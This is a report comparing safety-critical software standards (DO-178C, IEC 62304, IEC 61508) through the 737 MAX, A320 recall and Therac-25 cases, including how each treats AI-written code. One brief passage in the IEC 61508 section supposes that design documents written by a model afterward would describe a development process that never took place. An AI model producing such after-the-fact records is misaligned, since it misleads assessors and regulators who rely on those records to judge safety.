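The best evidence for Boeing's view is the flight before the Lion Air crash. The same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew, who switched off the electric trim and flew to their destination. But they switched it off only after several nose-down inputs, and the captain turned it back on once before leaving it off. The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on this flight and the two that crashed differed from what Boeing had assumed.

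Boeing said it took these assumptions from FAA guidance and used them on all its models, and the NTSB agreed that they were consistent with the regulations and guidance. The guidance told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would trim away heavy forces immediately. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), it also gave no clear direction on how to allow for several alerts at once. The guidance is a fair defense against the charge that Boeing invented a convenient standard, but a weaker defense of the simulator tests, because it did not require Boeing to leave out the fault most likely to set off MCAS.

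### Whether the code met its requirements

The flight recorder data suggest that the software behaved as designed. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The automatic inputs began after the crew retracted the flaps, and the next input came about five seconds after the pilots finished trimming the nose up. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted them again, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, where the sensors differed by about 59 degrees, the second input also came about five seconds after the captain stopped trimming. This behavior matches the NTSB's description of the design. The match does not prove that the code was free of errors, but the record contains no evidence that an error was a cause of either crash.

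Boeing's repair also suggests that the requirements were at fault, because it changed what the software had to do. If the original code had failed to meet its requirements, correcting the code would have been enough. Air101 (2019) reported that the FAA's deputy administrator told Congress the new MCAS could not act if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved.

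Reading the code, one of the four acts called review, was therefore unlikely to prevent the accidents. An alert programmer might have asked why the software relied on only one sensor, but the formal task was to check the code against a requirement, and the code met it. Verification had the same limit, because a test that fed in a high reading and expected the nose to go down would have passed.

Validation could have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. It required testing how ordinary airline pilots would respond in a realistic cockpit, with every resulting alarm, if one sensor gave a false reading just after takeoff. JATR found that nobody had marked MCAS for extra scrutiny of how pilots would interact with it, so nobody designed tests for that purpose.

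Acceptance could also have stopped the design, if the person accepting it had known what it did.

### Who accepted the assessment

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make some certification decisions on its behalf. Under this arrangement, called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing staff approved a large share of the work on the 737 MAX. A dedicated FAA office oversaw them and made the decisions the agency had kept.

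Most aviation authorities use delegation, and JATR wrote that even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. On the 737 MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel thought a shortage of FAA staff might have contributed. Some engineers in the oversight office had limited experience of important technical parts of the program. JATR also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Under such pressure, even an employee who is fully competent to judge a design may not be independent enough to reject it.

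Boeing's documentation made MCAS harder to review. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and it never submitted an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA group responsible for training requirements lacked a full account of it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes this more harshly, under headings such as "A Plan to Downplay MCAS".

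The certification rules for a modified aircraft were also too narrow, covering only each change and the areas it affected. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not cover them even though MCAS depended on them. JATR recommended that the FAA also examine whatever affects a change. Programmers who read only the changed lines of a program can similarly miss a problem when new code relies on old code that was adequate only for its previous use.

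### The A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), which reproduces the official account. The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation authority BEA, cites preliminary US information that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as control switched between the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which command the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

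On November 28, Airbus told airlines to stop using version L104 of the software on one model of this computer, the ELAC B, before each aircraft's next flight. EASA and the FAA made the instruction mandatory the same day. It affected around 6,000 aircraft (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*), about half the A320 family in service. About two-thirds needed only a return to the previous version, L103+, according to industry sources in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025). Some older aircraft needed replacement hardware.

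Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the notice to airlines, reports that the ELAC B is vulnerable to solar flares when it runs L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The problem did not affect earlier software on the ELAC B or any software on the newer ELAC E. Airbus had introduced L104 as part of its "Safety Beyond Standard" program.

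Officials have been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, still calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB used similar words about the software's design and also sent other aircraft parts to their manufacturers for examination.

### What level A leaves uncovered

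Radiation can change data in a computer without damaging the hardware. A particle that strikes a memory cell can flip one bit, turning a stored 5 (0101 in binary) into 13 (1101). The program then runs as written but uses the wrong number.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual protections. Several computers or channels can perform the same calculation and outvote one that gives a different answer. Software can also keep three copies of important data and repair a corrupted copy from the other two. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, used this technique on the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, after a hazard analysis identified the critical data. Regulators have published guidance on the problem for years.

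Why a software update would weaken these protections remains unexplained. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, found it hard to see how new software could make a computer more susceptible, unless somebody had removed protective code. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection for its data. Pont (2025), under the same title, wondered whether the larger program left too little memory for duplicate copies on older hardware. Daniels and Pont both call their explanations guesses.

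Neither Airbus's notice nor EASA's directive gives the software's level. A failure that could break up the aircraft would normally be classed as catastrophic, which implies level A, and Pont assumed the same. If so, the tests had to achieve MC/DC, but tests can achieve it without any memory fault occurring. Even a mathematical proof of the code usually assumes that the memory works correctly.

Level A checks would cover radiation if the requirements did. If L104's requirements called for protecting the new data and the code did not do so, an independent code reviewer should have noticed. Without such a requirement, the code could pass every comparison with the requirements and still be vulnerable. The public evidence does not show which of these happened, so it is not yet clear whether code review failed or could not have caught the problem. There is also no sign that the computer was assigned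 too low a level.

The evidence on the 737 MAX is much clearer. If Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation as catastrophic, the independent code review at level A would only have confirmed that the software correctly acted on one sensor. The higher class would have made a difference earlier, in the system's design. The NTSB explains that the hazard class determines the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing would have found it very hard to justify a design in which one faulty sensor could lead to a catastrophe.

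Line-by-line code review cannot fix a wrong requirement or a wrong software level, whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. An AI system that followed Boeing's original requirements perfectly would have reproduced the fault. Code review is still a good way to find coding mistakes, and neither case is evidence against it. But a developer who skips it because the software has a low level is relying entirely on the hazard analysis behind that level. A competent person therefore has to examine that analysis, and re-examine it when a change gives the software more authority or makes it depend on a sensor that can fail.

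## Radiation machines and infusion pumps under IEC 62304

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, had coding mistakes that its hazard analysis left out. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the US and Canada, and three of them died from the overdose or its complications. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. They note that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, but in the Therac-25 the code itself was wrong, so it is a better test than the 737 MAX of what code review can do.

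A company building such a machine today would normally follow IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software. Its first edition appeared in 2006, almost twenty years after the last of these accidents.

### A machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumors with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using about 100 times the current of an electron treatment. A filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their strength. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the high-current beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

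An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. An interlock keeps the beam off unless the equipment is in place. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these devices out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks.

A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from code for the Therac-6, an older machine that produced only X-rays. AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. The programmer left in 1986. When lawyers later questioned AECL employees, none could describe the programmer's education or experience. AECL had produced very little software documentation. The quality assurance manager told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of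 use.

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, that the computer would select the wrong energy. The analysis did not justify this number, which seems to cover only hardware faults.

### An edit within eight seconds

In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and turned on the beam. She had done this many times and typed quickly. This time, the sequence triggered a fault in the machine.

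1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the software recorded that data entry was complete.
2. The software looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. It was supposed to watch for edits during those eight seconds. But it cleared the flag that controlled this check after the first of several short delays, so it missed any later edit.
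4. The operator changed the mode to electron. A separate part of the program read the new mode and moved the turntable to match.
5. Once the magnets were ready, the software found that data entry was marked complete and continued with the old beam settings.

The screen and the turntable were now set for electrons, but the beam was set for X-rays. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition because the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first. The software apparently did not check the turntable's position against the beam settings.

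The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also displayed an underdose, because the strong beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator pressed a key to proceed, as she usually did after the machine's frequent harmless stops. The patient's prescription was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months after the overdose.

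AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. The clinic put it back into service, and in April the same sequence killed a second patient. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then repeated her keystrokes until they could trigger the fault. AECL reproduced it only after Hager explained how fast to type.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, a physicist found that students who edited the settings in unusual ways blew the machine's fuses, but nobody was hurt. The fuses blew because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off. The error injured people only on the Therac-25, which lacked independent protective hardware. This is strong evidence that such hardware protects patients. The circuits also made the error look like a nuisance, so the Therac-20's good record was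 weak evidence of how the code would behave without them.

### A counter that returned to zero

A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. To line up a patient, the operator could set the turntable to a position with a mirror and a light, where the beam was never supposed to come on.

While the machine prepared for treatment, the software ran a setup routine several hundred times. The software had to check the turntable unless a stored number was zero, and each run of the routine added one to that number.

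The number occupied one byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 produced zero, so the software skipped the check on every 256th run. The operator pressed the "set" button just as the number returned to zero, and the beam came on at full energy with only the mirror in its path. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL corrected the code by storing a fixed nonzero value each time instead of adding one.

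A competent reader would have had a good chance of noticing this error, since the code kept increasing a number that only had to be zero or nonzero. The Tyler error was harder to see because a reader had to consider several tasks running at once, a flag that one of them cleared too early, and an operator who typed quickly. Testing was also a poor way to find it. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that tests were unlikely to reveal every error that depends on the precise timing of an operator's actions. These machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident.

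### What outside reviewers found

At a meeting in March 1987, users complained that the software had not had an independent evaluation. AECL's representative replied that one "might not be possible". He also claimed that two outside experts had reviewed the software, but he could not name them. A review by unnamed experts is worth very little, because nobody can ask them what they examined or judge their competence.

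The FDA then required an independent safety analysis before it would approve AECL's corrections, and AECL hired a consultant to inspect the code for the most hazardous functions. For two of them, which spread the electron beam and selected its energy, the consultant found no path through the code that would make them misbehave. Because the code was complex and time was short, reading it was not enough to give much confidence in that result, and AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions.

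Outsiders had recommended similar hardware earlier. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an independent consultant and the Canadian regulator called for a separate device to verify the turntable's position. AECL suspected a faulty switch, modified it, and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. It announced the separate device and a hardware interlock for the turntable only after the 1987 accident in Yakima. That interlock would have kept the beam off even if nobody had found the counter error.

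### How IEC 62304 sets the class

Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer cannot argue, as AECL did, that a computer error is too improbable to matter. The standard has three software safety classes. MathWorks, which sells engineering software, summarizes them by the worst possible result of a failure: no injury for class A, non-serious injury for class B, and death or serious injury for class C. When setting the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, points out that this assumption applies only to setting the class and does not predict how often the software will fail.

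The manufacturer may then take account of safeguards outside the software, which can be hardware, a separate software system or a clinical procedure. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) made the classification depend on risk as well as harm, so software whose failure could hurt someone can still be class A if an external safeguard makes the remaining risk acceptable.

If a hardware safeguard fails once in 100,000 treatments and the software's failure probability is set at 1, the chance of an overdose is 1 in 100,000 per treatment, and the manufacturer must decide whether that is acceptable. If the manufacturer could use AECL's figure for the software instead, the estimate would fall to 1 in 10¹⁶, and the safeguard would seem like a waste of money.

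A clinical procedure is usually a weaker safeguard than hardware, and a software safety class that depends on people following one is sound only if the instructions are. After the second accident in Tyler, AECL sent clinics a letter telling them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and tape over the contacts. The letter did not describe the defect or the danger, and the FDA ordered AECL to write to its customers again.

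### An infusion pump with and without a flow limiter

A pump might deliver morphine to an adult after surgery at a prescribed dose of 2 milligrams an hour. If the bag contains 1 milligram per milliliter, the pump should deliver 2 milliliters an hour. A misplaced decimal point would raise the rate to 20 milliliters an hour, which could stop the patient's breathing.

The manufacturer could add a mechanical limiter that caps the flow at 4 milliliters an hour, whatever the software does. If its medical staff also have good evidence that 4 milligrams an hour would not seriously injure these patients, the classes might then be as follows.

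| Function | Failure to consider | Class without limiter | Class with limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose calculation | The pump runs ten times too fast | C | B |
| Alarm for air in the line | Air enters the patient's vein without warning | C | C |
| Display | It shows 0.2 when the rate is 2, so a nurse raises the rate tenfold | C | B |
| Usage log | Maintenance staff see the wrong number of running hours | A | A |

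The limiter lowers the class only where it controls the danger. It does not protect against air, so the alarm stays in class C. If the pump delivered a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, too little could also kill, so the dose calculation would stay in class C too.

The lower classes also depend on how the hospital uses the pump. The limiter controls volume, so if someone loads a bag ten times as concentrated, 4 milliliters an hour delivers 40 milligrams of morphine. A rate that is safe for an adult could be dangerous for a small child. The log belongs in class A only while nobody uses it to decide on treatment, so if doctors start using it to choose the next dose, the manufacturer has to reclassify it.

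The standard first classifies the software as a whole, which is class C here because of the alarm. Each part is also class C unless the manufacturer can explain how it is separated from the others. A usage log can stop the pump by filling the memory it shares with the dose calculation, even though its purpose is harmless.

In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of an iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra wireless communication drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths as of April 15, 2024. A reviewer who checked only whether the app calculated and displayed the right numbers would have missed its effect on the pump's battery.

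### What each class requires

The table sets out the main differences between the classes since the 2015 amendment.

| Work | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, requirements and system tests | Required | Required | Required |
| Architecture | Not required | Required | Required, including any separation between parts that controls a risk |
| Detailed design | Not required | Only a division into units | A design for each unit and its interfaces, which the manufacturer must also verify |
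| Unit verification | Not required | Chosen methods and acceptance criteria, with recorded results | The same, with additional criteria |
| Main records | Requirements, system test results, released version and known defects | Class A records, plus architecture, unit verification and integration test results | Class B records, plus the detailed design and its verification |

A unit is the smallest piece into which the manufacturer divides the software, and the manufacturer decides its size. LDRA quotes the rule that a class C unit must have a design with "enough detail to allow correct implementation". The company adds that in practice manufacturers verify and test software of every class, but to very different depths.

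The additional criteria for class C, which the manufacturer applies where they are relevant to the design, include the order of events, memory overflows, the handling of faults and behavior at the limits of a range. They cover both Therac-25 errors. In Tyler the software processed events in the wrong order, and in Yakima a number overflowed its byte. A manufacturer that applied the criteria seriously would have had to look for both kinds of error, although the standard does not prescribe how.

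IEC 62304 does not require a second person to read the code, even in class C. A manufacturer may verify a unit through inspection, testing, analysis tools or a combination of these, and the programmer who wrote the unit may also verify it. DO-178C, by contrast, requires an independent check of level A source code against its requirements.

According to Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*, the standard also prescribes no format for records, and an ordinary ticketing system may be enough to link a unit's design to its tests. This spares small companies some paperwork, but it also means that an auditor can find a complete set of records without learning whether anyone other than the author understood the code. At AECL, for example, a technician filled in a test form incorrectly, so the data appeared to prove that a correction did not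 work. Nobody at the company caught the mistake before sending the form, and AECL found it only after an FDA reviewer noticed the result.

IEC's *Medical device software* (2006) also excludes validation and final release of the device, even when the device is entirely software. Other standards cover these steps. For electrical medical equipment such as an infusion pump, IEC 60601-1 requires the person in charge of validating a programmable system to be independent of the design team, and that person may never see the source code.

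### Open-source libraries as SOUP

Software of unknown provenance (SOUP) covers both generally available software that was not developed for the medical device and previously developed software without adequate development records. Most open-source libraries are SOUP for the first reason, and many would also qualify for the second.

Suppose the infusion pump uses an open-source library to encrypt its messages to the hospital network. In every class, the manufacturer must record the library's name, supplier and exact version, and plan how to handle updates and patches. In classes B and C, it must also specify what the library must do in the pump and what hardware and software the library needs. If a library failure could contribute to a hazardous situation, the manufacturer must at least review any list of known defects the supplier publishes for that version and decide whether any could lead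 to harm.

These duties do not require the manufacturer to read the library's code or reconstruct its design. That is understandable, because a small pump company could hardly review a large encryption library well. But a list of known defects omits undiscovered ones, and an open-source project may not publish a proper list at all. The manufacturer then depends on its own tests and on limiting the damage the library can do, for example by running it on a separate processor that cannot command the pump's motor.

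Long use elsewhere is also weak evidence of safety, as the Therac-25's reused routines showed. Leveson and Turner wrote: "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". A library may have worked for ten years in web servers, but a restart after a crash usually harms nobody there.

Code that an AI model writes on request for a particular pump is new software for that device, so the manufacturer has to produce the design and verification records for its safety class. The definition of SOUP does not cover such code, even though nobody can fully document how the model produced it. The 2015 amendment also states that a device's complete software system cannot be SOUP. A more practical concern is that an AI assistant may add a library to solve a small problem. Somebody has to notice the addition, because the library brings its own defects and updates.

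### What the FDA requires

In the US, manufacturers also have to satisfy the FDA, whose *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes the software documents they should submit before selling a device. According to Innolitics' *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023), the guidance replaced three "levels of concern" from 2005 with two documentation levels, basic and enhanced, and endorsed IEC 62304. The guidance is a set of recommendations, but RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA wants manufacturers to justify the level they choose.

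The enhanced level applies if a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. At the basic level, the manufacturer submits a description of the software, its requirements and architecture, the risk management file and system test results, among other documents. The enhanced level adds the detailed design and the unit and integration test plans and results. In *Premarket Submissions of Device Software Functions*, Simons identified this test documentation as the heaviest new burden in the 2021 draft for devices that used to be in the middle level.

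The FDA assesses this risk before any safeguards, while IEC 62304 allows manufacturers to count safeguards outside the software. The morphine pump therefore needs the FDA's enhanced documentation with or without its flow limiter. If the manufacturer had used the limiter to put the dose calculation in class B, IEC 62304 would not require a detailed design for it, but the FDA would still expect one. The FDA's approach is harder to exploit, since a manufacturer cannot reduce the evidence required by overstating how reliable a safeguard is. Its disadvantage is that installing hardware safeguards, including the kind that would have saved the Therac-25's patients, does not reduce a manufacturer's paperwork.

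The FDA's quality-system rules govern how the manufacturer works, including the records it keeps but does not submit. Since February 2, 2026, these rules have incorporated ISO 13485:2016, the international quality-management standard for medical-device companies. The standard requires manufacturers to plan, review, verify and validate their designs, and to ensure that people whose work affects product quality are competent. AECL would have struggled to show that its programmer was competent, because its employees could not say what training the programmer had.

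The change may have weakened the requirement for an independent reviewer. The old rules required each formal design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, but is less explicit about independence. Both versions require reviewers to examine the design, but not to read the source code.

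These rules make no exception for machine-written code. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, like most aviation guidance on AI, concerns AI inside the product. A company that uses an AI assistant to write an ordinary dose calculation therefore has to rely mainly on the general software rules. Under those rules, a model could write class C code and an automated test system could verify each unit, if the manufacturer could justify its methods and had records of the results.

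### The second edition of IEC 62304

A second edition of IEC 62304 is in preparation and could cover review in more detail. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reported that the draft replaces the three classes with two levels. Level I largely corresponds to class A, and Level II combines classes B and C. The draft also extends the standard beyond medical devices to other health software.

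Sources disagree on when the second edition of IEC 62304 will be published. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* reports that the final draft stage began on May 22, 2026, with publication expected late in the year or later. In July, the Johner Institute wrote that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was about to issue a second committee draft. It expected a final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. The Johner account is more convincing because a committee draft comes before a final draft and the institute describes the working group's plans in detail. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) warns that the proposals may change and that manufacturers cannot yet use the draft to claim conformity.

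Merging classes B and C could require more work for the pump's dose calculation, because it would no longer fall into a milder class. But German committee members are discussing whether manufacturers could keep the old distinction within Level II by writing it into their development plans.

The instructions for the new edition also call for review methods that match the risk. Their examples for design reviews range in strictness from pair programming, in which two programmers work on the same code together, to formal review. If the final text keeps pair programming as an example, the committee should specify that both programmers must be human, because otherwise someone working alone with an AI assistant could claim to be pair programming.

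## Industrial and nuclear protection systems: IEC 61508 and Sizewell B

IEC 61508 is the general standard for industrial protection systems. It covers electronic and programmable systems that detect a dangerous condition and act on it, such as a controller that closes a valve before a tank bursts. The standard dates from 1998, and the current edition from 2010. It requires an assessor who is independent of the developers, with greater independence at higher criticality levels. IEC 62304, which covers medical device software, lets programmers verify their own code even in the strictest class.

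According to Lundteigen (2026) in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, engineers built these functions from electrical relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many doubted that software was suitable because they found it harder to understand and verify than relays, its faults could stay hidden until an unusual operating condition triggered them, and it was easy to change. The industry developed IEC 61508 in response to these doubts.

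### From tolerable risk to a safety integrity level

The criticality level in IEC 61508 is the safety integrity level (SIL), which engineers derive from how much a protective function must reduce a risk.

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the tank explodes if nothing intervenes. The company decides it can tolerate 0.00005 explosions a year, or one in 20,000 years. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.0005, so the protective function may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

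| SIL | Average probability of failure when needed, for functions needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think nobody can build and operate a function that reliable. But railway signaling uses it widely, because little else could prevent a collision.

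The company could also combine two safeguards. If it adds a mechanical relief valve that fails once in 20 demands, the programmable function can be allowed to fail once in 100, because 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. A value of 0.01 is on the border between two levels, and Lundteigen takes the stricter one, SIL 2. The multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. If one blocked pipe could disable both, and it is blocked on one demand in 1,000, the blockage alone gives a failure probability of 0.001, twice the permitted value.

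If the hazard analysis misses a second, equally frequent cause of high pressure, explosions will be twice as likely as the company intended, even though the protective function still meets its SIL.

### What the number means for software

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from maintenance records, but software doesn't wear out. It fails when conditions trigger a mistake already in it, which engineers call a systematic fault. The draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that nobody can in general calculate the probability of such failures. It still lets a developer treat the target as met after satisfying all the standard's requirements, so for software the 0.0005 target is mostly a convention about how much care is enough.

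Testing can support the number at this level, however, but not the one-in-a-billion rate in aviation. A function that failed once in 2,000 demands would have about a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 random demands without a failure. So 6,000 successes in a row give roughly 95% confidence that the function fails no more than once in 2,000 demands. A test rig could simulate 6,000 demands, although the tank itself would take 60,000 years to produce them. The strictest end of SIL 4 would require about 300,000 demands without a failure.

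This kind of testing requires simulated demands that resemble real ones and testers who know the right response to each. The count of tests starts again if anyone changes the program, so a project that regenerates its code with an AI model every week would never reach the required number.

### The place of human review among the techniques

IEC 61508 lists techniques in long tables and grades them by SIL. Some are mandatory. A developer who omits a "highly recommended" technique must explain why, but may replace a "recommended" one without giving a reason.

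In the table for avoiding design faults that Lundteigen reproduces, inspections and walk-throughs are one of six options, from which the developer must choose at least one. The others include checklists, simulation and formal methods. The table has no recommendation for inspection at SIL 1 and recommends it from SIL 2 upward, with increasing thoroughness. The software part of the 2010 edition is firmer, recommending formal inspection at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommending it at SIL 3 and 4. Even at SIL 4, a developer with a convincing justification could omit it.

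The techniques are meant to produce evidence of 16 properties, including correctness, simplicity, predictability and the ability to be safely modified. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, explains that more than 200 requirements govern how developers work, and that the properties should result from this process rather than being built in separately. The post asks whether this would still be possible with AI-generated code but does not answer.

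The answer probably depends on how much of the process the developer keeps. If engineers write the requirements and design, and a model writes small functions that the engineers verify, most of the evidence is still available. If the model turns a loose request directly into a finished program, much of that evidence is never created. Design documents written by the model afterward would describe a process that did not take place.

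### Who may assess the work

The compulsory check is the functional safety assessment, in which independent people judge whether the project has met the standard's requirements. The table gives the minimum independence for assessing the design and development of the system, including its software. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the original table from the standard's 2010 edition.

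| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Enough | Enough in easier cases | Not enough | Not enough |
| Another department | More than required | Preferable in harder cases | Enough in easier cases | Not enough |
| Another organization | More than required | More than required | Preferable in harder cases | Required |

Relying on in-house assessors is harder to justify if the developers have little experience with similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new. A company that relied on AI-written code for the first time in a SIL 3 project would have trouble arguing that its own assessors were enough.

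Omron, which makes industrial controls, cites a note in the standard that lets a large company count an internal group as "another organization" if the group's management and resources are separate from those of the developers. A small company may have to look outside even for one independent person. Intertek (2026) offers independent assessments for SIL 3 and above, so it has a commercial interest in a strict reading of the requirement.

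Process plants often follow IEC 61511, a standard derived from IEC 61508 for companies that build protection systems from certified products and operate them. According to ABB, another controls manufacturer, IEC 61511 has looser requirements for independence and does not tie them to the SIL. A company therefore has to decide at the start which of the two standards its assessments will follow.

The assessment is also less thorough than its name suggests. Lundteigen describes one or two people who prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two conducting interviews and checking samples of the main documents. One item on her example checklist is whether comments in the program explain its complex parts, which an assessor can judge without working out whether the logic is right. The assessors base their acceptance on other people's evidence, which works only if someone has already done the detailed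 checking well.

The assessors and everyone else responsible for safety must be competent, and the company must document their competence. The 2010 edition calls for companies to consider each person's training, technical knowledge and experience, and to do so more rigorously when the possible harm, the SIL or the novelty of the design is greater. An engineer who has reviewed valve logic for 20 years meets that test for valve logic, but the company would need further evidence that the same engineer can spot the mistakes of a language model, whose code may look tidy even where it is wrong.

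### Tool classes T1 to T3

IEC 61508 sorts development tools by what a fault in the tool could do to the finished program.

| Class | Effect of a fault in the tool | Conventional example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None, because the tool's output cannot contribute to the executable program | Text editor | A model that summarizes meeting notes |
| T2 | It can leave a defect undiscovered but cannot create one | Coverage analyzer | A model that reviews code |
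| T3 | It can put a defect into the program, directly or indirectly | Compiler | A model that writes code |

An AI code generator belongs in T3 because it supplies content the engineer did not think of, and some of that content will end up in the program. A developer might argue that the generator is only a fast text editor, since an engineer accepts every line, but an editor is in T1 because the engineer decides what to type.

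For both T2 and T3 tools, the developer needs documentation of what the tool does and must assess how far the project relies on it and how it could fail. For T3 tools, the developer also needs evidence that the tool behaves as documented, either from successful use under similar conditions or from validation. Developers can rarely provide either kind of evidence for a coding model, for the same reasons that make it hard to qualify under DO-178C. If this evidence is missing, the standard requires effective measures to control the failures that tool faults could cause. Developers who use AI-written code will realistically have to rely on these measures and persuade the assessor that they are effective.

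The standard also highly recommends certified tools at every SIL, so a developer who uses an uncertified model has to explain that choice even at the lowest level.

Manufacturers of safety controllers restrict the code engineers can write. Lundteigen cites ABB's safety manual, which bans loops in safety functions written in the controller's text-based language. The programming software also checks each program against a set of rules and refuses to load it into the controller if it breaks certain ones. Engineers build most functions from certified blocks. A model working in this environment has far fewer ways to go wrong than one writing ordinary C++, but it can still connect the wrong sensor to a valve, because doing so breaks no rule.

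### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. IEC registered the final draft of the software part on June 1, 2026, and voting on that part and on the general requirements is due to close on November 13. Analog Devices expects publication in late 2026 or early 2027. The Finnish consultancy Gofore predicted 2027 in *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025).

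According to the summary of changes in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the new edition has more detailed requirements on competence and sets levels of independence for assurance activities in general. The 2025 draft had separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment, so the people who do the detailed checking would also have to meet graded independence requirements. The summary for the software part lists new requirements for development tools. In the draft, a compulsory annex classifies each tool by how the project uses it, so the same model could be in different classes on two projects.

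The draft edition also addresses AI that performs a safety function. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting this. Its text mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults, which it advises against from SIL 2 upward, but an AI system would struggle to meet the other requirements. The new draft refers to three technology classes from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a 2024 technical report. Existing safety standards can be applied to Class I. The draft covers Class II only in combination with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, and for Class III it allows a SIL only for the hardware. Gofore's author suggests that the subject is still far from mature.

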